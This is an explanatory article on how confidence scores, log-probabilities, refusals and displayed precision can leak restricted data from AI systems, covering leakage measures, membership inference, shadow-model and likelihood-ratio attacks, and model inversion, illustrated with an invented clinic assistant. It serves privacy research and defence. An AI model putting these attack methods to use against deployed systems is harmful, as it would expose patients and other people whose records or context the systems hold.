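# What confidence scores, refusals and rounding reveal about hidden data in AI systems

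## What an AI interface returns besides its answer

An AI system that answers questions usually returns more than the answer. Many systems attach a number for how likely the answer is to be right, and some give programmers the probability of every word. A system may also visibly decline to answer. All of these outputs can vary with data that the operator wants to keep from the user, such as a medical record in the training set or a document the system has just looked up. Such data is called *restricted information*, which the system can use but the user should not learn. An output that varies with restricted information can act as a *side channel*, meaning that someone who watches it closely may learn about the hidden data even if the answer text contains none of it.

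### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes: an email into "spam" or "not spam", an X-ray into "fracture" or "no fracture". A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each class. These scores, the *logits*, can be any size, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

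exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example with six classes, where logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The fifth class has the highest probability, and an interface would normally show 0.74 beside it.

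That number is a *confidence score*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the network's probability of being correct, and calls it calibrated if, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Many networks are poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, whereas the two were about equal for an older five-layer design. Poor calibration makes a score less useful to an honest user, but the score still depends on hidden data, because it is computed from the input and the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and depend on the training records.

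A language model works the same way with a much larger set of classes. It predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives illustrative probabilities for the token after "so long and thanks for", with 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The system picks one, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

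Programming interfaces report the probability that the model gives to a token as a logarithm, called a *log-probability* or logprob. In the example, the logprob is about −0.82 for "all" and −0.26 for "the". These add up to −1.08, the logarithm of 0.34, which is the probability of the whole phrase "all the". OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, describes a setting that returns the logprob of each output token and up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, the interface gives the placeholder value −9999.0 to any token outside the 20 most likely.

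A chat user without access to logprobs can ask the model how sure it is. An answer such as "90%" is called *verbalised confidence*. The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its reply, and doesn't necessarily calculate it from its probabilities.

### What sits around the model

In a working product, developers place a *system prompt* before the user's question. It contains instructions and sometimes data, and developers usually keep it hidden. It can run to thousands of tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin report for Anthropic's assistant Claude. A language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, so the system prompt can affect the probability of every word in the answer, even if the answer never quotes or mentions it.

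The same goes for text the system fetches. A *retrieval store* is a collection of documents, such as manuals, case files or emails, that the system searches when a user asks a question. The system copies the matching passages into the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the question. The user may see the answer without ever seeing those passages.

Other components filter the model's inputs and outputs. An *output filter* checks the model's draft and passes, alters or blocks it (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). One common type, the *memorisation filter*, blocks text that matches the model's training data. A *query filter* rejects suspicious inputs. Some query filters pool the queries of different users to catch an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts, so one user's question can affect how the system treats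 another's.

The model may also decline to answer without a filter, because developers train it on examples in which the right output politely declines. An outside observer often cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the output, so *refusal* here means any response that withholds an answer.

### What users can see and what operators hide

A user of such a system can observe the answer text, the confidence value, the digits of that value, and whether an answer came at all. The digits deserve separate mention. *Displayed precision* is the number of digits or categories in which an interface shows a score, whatever precision the model uses internally. The winning probability in the six-class example is 0.738 to three places. An interface could show it as 73.8%, as 74% or as "high", and a user who sees only "high" will miss most small changes in the underlying number. (The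 number of distinct outputs also limits how many bits one reply can carry, its *channel capacity*; *mutual information* is the average number of bits that the output does give away about a secret.)

An AI interface's outputs can reveal four kinds of restricted information, of which training records are the best studied. MIT's online lecture *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can establish that a particular person's record was in the training set learns that the person has HIV, without seeing the record. *Membership inference* means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. To test it, researchers include a record with 50% probability and have an attacker guess whether it was included. An attacker who has learned nothing is right half the time.

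The next kind of hidden data is context, which includes the system prompt and whatever the system retrieved. Other users' queries are also at risk wherever a component pools them. The last kind is details of the model itself, such as its architecture and weights. The MIT lecture uses the example of an image-labelling service. The provider has spent heavily on the model and doesn't want anyone to copy it, yet it returns a full set of class probabilities to any paying caller, perhaps 1,000 times an hour.

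How much a user can do with these outputs depends on their access. *Black-box access* means that the user can send queries and see outputs but cannot see the weights or internal states. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that attackers have black-box access and also know which filters the system runs and how those filters work. This assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because many components come in a few standard versions and configurations seldom stay secret.

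Training records can have a formal protection that the other kinds lack. *Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. In the version that the MIT lecture gives, a training procedure A satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record and any set S of possible results,

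Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and the allowance δ at zero, adding one patient's record can make any given trained model at most about 10.5% more likely. Smaller values of ε and δ protect privacy better but can make the model less accurate. A guarantee about the training set does not cover system prompts or retrieved files, which the model receives after training.

### Side channels and their neighbours

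A side channel is an observable feature of a system, other than the content the system is meant to convey, that depends on restricted information. A confidence score does have intended content, which is how far to trust the answer. If the score also changes depending on whether one patient's record is in the training set, that dependence is the side channel.

Security engineers often use the term more narrowly. The entry for "side-channel attack" in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers leakage from an encryption system through features such as timing, power consumption and electromagnetic or acoustic emissions. Debenedetti and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning without the physical signals. They compare the filters they study to the error messages of an encryption service, which can expose secrets even when the encryption is sound.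 Their definition counts only what an attacker learns from the components around a model beyond what the model alone would reveal, so it would exclude the confidence score of a bare classifier. The broader definition covers leaks from both the model and the components around it, so it better suits a user who sees one interface and cannot tell its parts apart.

The simpler failure is direct disclosure, where the answer text contains the secret, so nobody has to infer it. For example, a coding assistant might print a private access key from its training data.

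A *covert channel* differs in that somebody builds it on purpose. NIST's glossary defines it as a channel that lets "two cooperating entities" pass information in breach of the system's security policy. The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. One of the escape routes Lampson listed was the bill. The program's owner has to get a copy, so a dishonest program can encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it takes "more far-reaching measures". Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and kept the word "covert" for effects that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the load a program puts on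 the machine.

A confidence score, like the bill, has a legitimate purpose and can also carry extra information. Unlike the bill, it does so without a dishonest program putting the information there. The score depends on hidden data as a by-product of ordinary computation, and the developers may not know that it does.

Network channels, finally, can leak information to an eavesdropper who sits between the user and the service and never sees the interface. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers that could often tell from only the size and timing of encrypted packets whether someone had asked one of 28 language models about the legality of money laundering. The user, by contrast, reads confidence scores and refusals on the screen or through the programming interface.

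### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions in text and shows a confidence value to one decimal place, computed from the model's probabilities. It declines some questions about patients. Behind the screen it holds all four kinds of restricted information:

| Restricted information | In the clinic | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Past consultations | The model's weights |
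| Hidden context | House rules, a list of specially protected patients, current patient files | System prompt and retrieval store |
| Other users' queries | Questions that patients typed today | A query filter that pools requests |
| Model details | Architecture and weights | The model itself |

Ana, a visitor with black-box access, asks which of the clinic's leaflets would suit her neighbour, Daniel Weller. The assistant recommends the general leaflet, with a confidence of 71.2%. She asks again with a made-up name and gets the same text, but with a confidence of 88.6%. Weller's file in the store mentions diabetes. The retrieved passage moved some probability from the general leaflet to the diabetes leaflet, which lowered the score even though a house rule kept the diabetes leaflet out of the answer. Ana cannot be sure of this from two numbers, since a change of name alone might shift the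 score a little, but the difference gives her a reason to keep asking.

Ana could also use the assistant's refusals to check her guesses about who is a patient. Suppose it declines every question about a real patient but answers "no such patient" for everyone else. It is then a *yes/no oracle*, a system whose behaviour reliably tells a user whether a guess about a secret is right.

### The argument from clean text

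The clinic's manager reads the log of Ana's session, finds no patient data in any answer and concludes that nothing leaked. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. A user with black-box access learns about restricted information only from what the system returns.
2. The answer text is the only thing the system returns.
3. The answer text contains no restricted information.

These premises imply that Ana learned nothing restricted. The first is close to a definition if "what the system returns" includes response times and missing responses. The manager can check the third by reading the text, although a text that contains no secret may still hint at one through its wording. The second premise is false because the clinic's assistant returns a percentage with every answer. Similarly, OpenAI's documented interface has separate fields for message content and refusals, and can also return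 log-probabilities.

Refuting the premise does not prove that anything leaked. The manager can still make the weaker claim that the system's other outputs do not depend on restricted information. This is true of some outputs. For example, Ana learns nothing about Weller from a fixed disclaimer under every answer. But the claim is hard to defend for the confidence value, because the model computed it from input that included Weller's file. The manager's best remaining reply is that the dependence may be tiny. If the file changes the score only in its ninth decimal place, and the display shows one decimal, Ana will almost always see the same percentage with or without the file.

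## How to measure what a score or a refusal gives away

In the last reply, the clinic manager conceded that the confidence value depends on Daniel Weller's file and disputed only how much. Computer scientists who study leaks measure this in bits, a unit from information theory, which began with Claude Shannon's work on sending messages over unreliable lines. They treat the leaky system as such a line, where the secret goes in at one end and whatever the user can observe comes out at the other.

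### Uncertainty before and after

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an observer is about a secret. If the secret X has the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. With n equally likely values this comes to log₂ n, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a random four-digit PIN has log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Uneven odds lower the entropy. If Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that Weller is a patient, her uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, because she already has a good idea of the answer.

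Now let Y be an output that she observes, such as a score or a refusal, and let H(X|Y) be the entropy that remains on average once she has seen it. *Mutual information* is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

*Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) defines leakage in general as the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains once the output is seen. Leakage is zero if the output does not depend on the secret, and it equals the initial uncertainty, H(X), if the output fully determines the secret.

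Suppose Ana starts with even odds on whether Weller is a patient, and the assistant refuses 90% of questions about patients and 10% of questions about anyone else. If she asks about Weller, a refusal raises her estimate to 90% and an answer lowers it to 10%. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so she has learned 0.53 of the original 1 bit from one question.

### The chance of guessing in one try

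Because mutual information is an average, it can rank two leaks in the wrong order. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two programs each process a random 64-bit key. The first prints the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits of the key. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, which makes the second look slightly worse. But the first program reveals the complete key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 2⁵⁵ equally likely candidates.

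Smith's alternative starts from the threat itself, an attacker who gets one guess. Before seeing any output, the attacker should guess the most probable value, and succeeds with probability

V(X) = max p(x)

After seeing an output y, the attacker guesses the value that is now most probable. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of success is

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · max p(x|y)

where the sum runs over outputs and each maximum over secrets. *Min-entropy leakage* is the gain between the two, as a logarithm:

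log₂ [ V(X|Y) / V(X) ]

The name comes from min-entropy, which is −log₂ V(X). By this measure, the program that sometimes prints the whole key leaks about 61 bits, and the other still leaks 9 bits.

In the clinic, Ana's chance of guessing right rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.85 bits. The two measures differ by a larger factor when the signal is weak. If the assistant refused 60% of questions about patients and 40% of the others, mutual information would be 0.03 bits, but Ana would guess right 60% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage would be 0.26 bits.

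An operator seldom knows what an attacker wants to find out. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) therefore define maximal leakage as the largest gain in guessing success, measured in bits, over everything an attacker might want to infer from the hidden data. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the output makes a correct guess about any secret at most 2^ℓ times as likely. They also prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than the mutual information and can exceed it by any factor.

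A gain must still be judged against the attacker's initial chance of guessing the secret. Telling an attacker whether one particular PIN is correct raises their chance of guessing the right PIN from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That counts as a full bit of min-entropy leakage, although the attacker remains almost as ignorant as before (the mutual information is 0.0015 bits). When a secret has two equally likely values, such as whether someone's record is in a training set, one bit of leakage reveals it completely.

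### The most that one output can carry

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that a given system could produce under any probabilities for the secret:

C = max I(X;Y)

where the maximum is over all choices of p(x). An upper limit on it needs no knowledge of the system's inner workings. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output minus what remains once the secret is known. The second term is never negative, so I(X;Y) is at most H(Y). If the output has N possible values, its entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and then it is log₂ N. Hence

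I(X;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that if the secret fully determines a program's output, the program's capacity is exactly log₂ N, where N is the number of possible outputs. The same limit holds for guessing. If an attacker's chance of guessing the secret is V(X) before seeing the output, it is at most N × V(X) afterwards, because each possible output contributes at most V(X).

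A score from 0 to 1 with one decimal can take eleven values: 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. With d decimals, there are 10^d + 1 possible values, because the scale includes both 0 and 1. One score can therefore reveal at most log₂(10^d + 1) bits.

| What the user sees | Possible outputs | Most bits per output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or refusal | 2 | 1.0 |
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | 3 | 1.6 |
| Score with one decimal | 11 | 3.5 |
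| Score with two decimals | 101 | 6.7 |
| Score with three decimals | 1,001 | 10.0 |

The clinic's display belongs in the last row, since 71.2% is 0.712. Each further decimal adds about 3.3 bits. Some displays reveal fewer bits than their row lists. When a model chooses between two classes, for instance, the chosen class's probability can't be below 0.5, which leaves 51 two-decimal values, or 5.7 bits. An interface that shows several scores at once can reveal more bits than its row lists, because there are more possible combinations of values.

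All these figures are ceilings, and a real output may leak far less. If the assistant took its confidence value from a fixed public table with one entry per topic and showed it to ten decimals, the ceiling would be 33.2 bits, but the value would leak nothing about Weller's file. Issa and colleagues prove that leakage is zero exactly when the output and the secret are independent. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives a similar example, in which one password check leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits about a random 64-bit password. The check would reach its ceiling of 1 bit if success and failure were equally likely.

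So a designer can reduce either the number of possible outputs or how much they depend on the secret. Having fewer outputs limits the possible leak, even if nobody understands how the model computes its scores. Rounding a score can never increase the leak, because the rounded score is computed from the full score alone, but the limit doesn't show how much of the actual leak rounding has removed. Reducing the dependence can in principle leave every digit on the screen, but then somebody has to show that the dependence is small. The manager's claim about the ninth decimal place is a claim that the dependence is small, and the jump from 71.2% to 88.6% in Ana's session is evidence against it.

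### How queries add up

Users can ask more than once. If each reply has N possible values, n replies have Nⁿ possible sequences, so together they can reveal at most n · log₂ N bits.

To determine a random four-digit PIN with certainty, an attacker needs at least as many possible sequences of responses as there are PINs, which is 10,000. Thirteen answer-or-refuse signals allow only 8,192 sequences, so the attacker needs at least 14, which allow 16,384. A score from 0 to 1 rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so the attacker needs at least two scores, which allow 10,201 sequences.

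Those minimums assume that every reply divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. A system would give such replies if it refused whenever the PIN was in the upper half of a range the attacker named. An ordinary PIN check tests only one candidate at a time, so an attacker needs about 5,000 attempts on average.

Asking the same question again helps only if chance plays a part in each reply, since otherwise the output is always the same. Even then, Issa and colleagues prove that two outputs together leak at most the sum of what each leaks alone, provided that they are related only through the secret. Small leaks can still add up to near certainty. Suppose, as before, that the system refuses 60% of the time for patients and 40% for others, and that it decides afresh each time. With one reply, Ana guesses right 60% of the time. If she asks 101 times and goes with the majority, she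 is right about 98% of the time.

Operators can't rely on random noise alone to hide a value because, as Alvim points out, an attacker who repeats a query often enough can average the noise away. Storing the first noisy answer and returning it every time may not help either, because the attacker can word the same query differently, and software cannot always recognise that the two versions are equivalent.

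For language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) found that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the number of bits each query leaks.

### How experimenters score an attack

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large neural network, because that would require knowing the probability of every output for every possible secret. Experimenters instead build an attack and count how often it succeeds. In membership inference, they usually test the attack on equal numbers of members (records from the training set) and non-members. *Attack accuracy* is the share of these records that the attack classifies correctly. Blind guessing gets about 50% right, so an accuracy of 60% looks like a moderate leak and 50.05% looks like no leak.

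*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to explain why an attack's accuracy can mislead. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%. Among 100,000 people, the first attack exposes 100 with certainty, while the second gives an attacker almost no reason to believe its answer about any one person.

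Two rates show the difference. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Most attacks compute a number for each record and label the record a member if that number exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that the false-positive rate is very low, for example 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate there. An attack that does no better than chance would then find 0.1% of members.

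One simple attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures labels a picture a member of the training set if the model gives a high probability to its correct class. The attack was 60% accurate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members, and of the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Its accuracy came largely from recognising non-members, which is a much smaller threat to privacy.

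Many papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing and 1.0 means a perfect attack (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). AUC has the same weakness as accuracy. More than half of it comes from thresholds at which the attack misclassifies most non-members as members, which no sensible attacker would use. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) adds that both AUC and accuracy can reflect biases in the test data. For example, if the non-member texts are all newer than the members, an attack may tell them apart by date and appear to have detected training data.

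A positive result is also less reliable when members are rarer. For example, an attack might have a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a test with 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members, it would flag 500 members and 50 non-members. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 were members, it would flag 10 members and 99 non-members. The two rates are the same in both cases, which is one reason to report them.

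Even the true-positive rate can hide a serious leak if experimenters calculate it over a whole population. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives a deliberately absurd example, a defence called "name and shame" that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training set and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 50,000 records the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records would make the defence look even better.

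Real classifiers show a similar pattern. On a standard set of 50,000 images, Aerni and colleagues ran a strong attack that compares the target model with 64 others trained on random halves of the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members across the population, but its success rate for the most vulnerable record was 99.9%. If a clinic's model behaved this way, the average would hide the risk to the patient whose record was most exposed.

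Measuring each record separately is the obvious remedy, but it requires training many models. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) finds two faults in the usual shortcuts. Experimenters who draw all their training sets from one fixed pool overestimate the leak. And if they combine results from many people, the false-positive rate may be 0.1% overall but much higher for some people than for others.

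### A limit that holds for every record

An experiment shows what one attack achieved, but a better attack might achieve more. Differential privacy limits what any attack could achieve. When the allowance δ is zero, the inequality given earlier means that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(ε). This guarantee can apply to a training procedure or to an interface that adds noise to each score. It is a worst-case limit because it must hold for every record and every set of outputs. The probabilities come only from the system's own randomness, not from averaging over patients, so protecting most patients well cannot make up for exposing one.

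The limit can be restated in the experimenters' terms, as a limit on true-positive and false-positive rates. Let D contain Weller's record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of outputs that would lead an attacker to declare Weller a member. The probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate for Weller if the system holds D, and its false-positive rate if the system holds D′. So the true-positive rate is at most exp(ε) times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 0.1 limits the true-positive rate to 0.11%, and an ε of 1 limits it to 0.27%. With an ε of 8 the formula gives 298%, which offers no protection because a true-positive rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

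Weak privacy guarantees are common in practice, and Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with an ε of around 50. But a high ε does not prove that a system leaks. In their tests, models trained with noise too weak for any meaningful guarantee still resisted attacks better than five defences that offered no guarantee.

If a fixed rule makes the assistant always refuse when Weller's record is present and always answer when it is absent, a refusal has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no finite ε satisfies the definition's inequality. The channel carries only one bit, the lowest ceiling in the table, but that bit is enough to reveal whether the record is present.

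Repeated queries can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. According to *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta, 2018), n outputs that each satisfy differential privacy with ε together satisfy it with n · ε. Twenty noisy scores with an ε of 0.1 each therefore have a combined ε of 2, which means one record can change the probability of a given set of results by a factor of up to 7.4. This sum applies when the system consults the protected records anew for each reply. If the guarantee covers the model's training and the model answers from its weights alone, more queries do not weaken it.

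## Confidence scores and the training data

Without differential privacy, there is no guaranteed limit on how much one training record can change a model's output. Training on a record often makes the model more confident about it, so confidence scores can be evidence of what the training set contained.

### Why training records get higher scores

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a penalty called the *loss*. For one record, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.01. Training raises p for the records in the training set, often over many passes, and raises it for a new record only to the extent that the new record resembles them.

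A model *overfits* when it learns quirks of its training records that don't hold for the wider population. It then does better on those records than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that leakage can grow with this gap. They used Google's model-building service to train a model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. It was 99.9% accurate on its 10,000 training records and 65.9% accurate on new ones. Their attack's precision, the share of records it labelled as training records that really were, was 93.5%. With only two purchasing styles, the model's accuracy on new records rose to 98.4% and the attack's precision fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

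Overfitting explains only part of the leakage. A model from Amazon's service had 100% accuracy on training records and 50.4% on new ones, a wider gap than Google's model had, yet it leaked less. Shokri and colleagues attributed this to differences in the models' type and structure, which neither company disclosed. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues found that a ten-class image classifier with 90% accuracy on new pictures was easier to attack at low false-positive rates than a classifier for a harder task with 65% accuracy, although both classified all their training pictures correctly.

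### The shadow-model attack

An attacker can see the target's score for a record but doesn't know what the score would have been without that record in the training set. Shokri and colleagues got round this by building imitations of the target, called *shadow models*, whose training data they chose themselves. The method has five steps:

1. Gather records similar to the target's training data. For each shadow model, divide some of them at random into an "in" group and an "out" group.
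2. Train the shadow model on its "in" group, with the same algorithm or commercial service that produced the target.
3. Run both groups through the shadow model and store the class probabilities it returns, each labelled "in" or "out".
4. Train a further classifier, the attack model, to predict that label from the probabilities and the record's correct class.
5. Query the target with the record of interest and give its probabilities to the attack model.

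A company's training data is usually private, but the attack still worked when the first step used poor substitutes. With invented shopping records that matched the real ones only in how often customers bought each product, precision was 79.5%. Shokri and colleagues also started with no data, making up random records and altering them until the target classified them with high confidence, which took about 156 queries per record. Precision was then 89.6%, although the attack found only 53% of members, compared with 99% with real data. In this version the attacker uses confidence scores twice, first to build the imitations and then to judge the record.

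These figures come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, precision would fall from 93.5% to about 13%. Carlini and colleagues reran the shadow-model attack on image classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.3% of the members of a ten-class training set and 1.6% of the members of a hundred-class one. So the attack gave strong evidence that models leak information about their training data, but it was poor at exposing a particular person.

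### When membership is the secret

The attacker in these experiments already has the whole record, so learning that a shopping history was in a retailer's training set adds little. Membership matters when people are included in the dataset because of something private, as with the model trained only on patients with HIV.

Shokri and colleagues also attacked a Google-built model trained on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas, which predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as age, diagnosis and length of stay. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. For Daniel Weller, the clinic's possible patient, a correct "member" label would reveal that he had consulted the clinic, unless the training set covered every adult in town.

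A medical model can also reveal more about someone than whether their record was in the training data. If the model learns a real link between visible traits and a genetic risk, anyone can use that link to infer the risk for people who never contributed data. Deleting one person's record wouldn't prevent that. Shokri and colleagues therefore set such inferences aside and measured only the extra risk people take on by letting a model train on their data.

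### A separate test for each record

A high score can also mean that a record is easy to classify. A clear photograph of a truck may get 99% from any decent classifier, whether or not it was in the training set, while an unusual one may get 99% only if it was. A single threshold for all records can't separate these cases. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues instead compares a record's score with the scores it gets from models trained with and without that record.

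They trained up to 256 shadow models on random halves of the data, so that each record was in half of the training sets. For each record, they then collected the probabilities that the shadow models gave to its correct class and converted them with

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities for training records crowd together just below 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a tiny step, but the odds of being right rise about tenfold, and φ goes from 4.6 to 6.9. On this scale the scores for one record roughly follow a bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe. The attacker fits one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, then computes

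Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's φ) / (height of the "out" curve at the target's φ)

A ratio above 1 points to membership, and a larger ratio is stronger evidence.

Suppose a clinic's classifier gives 99% to the correct class for Weller's record, so that φ is 4.6. Shadow models trained with his record average 5.0, those trained without it average 2.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2.6²/2 − 0.4²/2), or about 27. If Ana had thought there was a 10% chance that his record was in the training set, she should now raise that to about 75%. For another patient, whose case is routine, the averages are 5.0 and 4.5, and the same 99% gives a ratio of 0.9, which is very slight evidence against membership.

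This attack found many more members than earlier ones had. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of members for the ten-class image model and 27.6% for the hundred-class model. Its overall accuracy on the ten-class model was 63.8%, only about four points above the shadow-model attack. It requires a large number of shadow models. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. Its true-positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

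*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA loses much of its advantage on models whose developers took standard steps against overfitting, and that its precision drops further when few of the tested records were in the training data. At extremely low false-positive rates, repeated runs often flagged different records. The ranking of records by risk was more consistent, so an operator can use the attack to look for vulnerable records but shouldn't trust the exact list from one run.

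### Model inversion

Unlike membership inference, which starts from a complete record, *model inversion* starts from an incomplete one and uses the model's output to infer what is missing. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) tried this on a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions. A user of the platform BigML had published the tree, which was built from a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner.

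The attacker knows most of a person's other answers. They fill in "yes" and then "no" for infidelity and note which branch of the tree each version reaches. BigML published how many training records had reached each branch, and the tree's confidence values are calculated from these counts. The attacker picks the answer that is more probable given the counts and the overall frequency of "yes".

Every "yes" this attack produced was correct, but it found only 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, about 12 out of 57. In a larger survey that asked about pornography, every "yes" was again correct, but the attack found under 1% of the people who had said yes. These results required the full description of the tree. With black-box access, precision was 86% in the first survey and 39% in the second, where always guessing "no" would have been right more often overall. The risk fell mainly on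 people whose answers were in the training data, since precision was much worse for everyone else.

The same paper is better known for reconstructing faces from confidence scores. Fredrikson and colleagues trained networks to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. An attacker who has only a person's name starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's confidence in that name. Crowd workers then compared the result with five photographs and could also answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, they were right about 75% of the time, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. Two more complex networks produced blurrier faces, and workers were less accurate with them.

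Most of these reconstructions used the network's internals to work out which way to adjust the pixels. An outsider has to estimate the direction from confidence scores alone, which takes about 20,000 queries per adjustment for an image of 10,304 pixels. This was practical for the simplest network, where it took about a minute per face, but it would have taken 50 to 80 days for the other two.

The attack produces an image that the network strongly associates with a label, not an actual training photograph. The image resembled a person only because each label stood for one person. When Shokri and colleagues looked at inversion on a classifier for animals and vehicles, the images were unrecognisable, and the best of them vaguely resembled an average truck.

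Later attacks improved by narrowing the search. The attack in *The Secret Revealer* (2020) first learned from public images what faces generally look like, and improved identification by about 75% over earlier methods. The paper also proves that more predictive models are more open to inversion, because the attack relies on a strong link between a label and its features. Reducing overfitting, which helps against membership inference, may therefore do little against inversion.

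### Language models and the problem of flawed tests

Attacks on language models use the same idea. They average −log p over the tokens of a text and treat an unusually low result as a sign that the text was in the training data. Several papers reported success with refinements of this method.

Many of their tests had the bias described earlier, with non-members newer than members, because researchers can't assign texts at random when somebody else trained the model. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that "blind" classifiers, which never query the language model, can tell such groups apart. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words found 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate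 of 5%, far more than the best published attack. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six datasets and found strong differences of this kind in every one that researchers built after the model's release.

This objection holds for those tests, and their success rates should be discarded. It doesn't apply to the classifier experiments above, in which researchers split the data at random before training. It also doesn't rule out leaks from language models, because a bad test can also hide a leak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared matched and mismatched test sets for the same models. For web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

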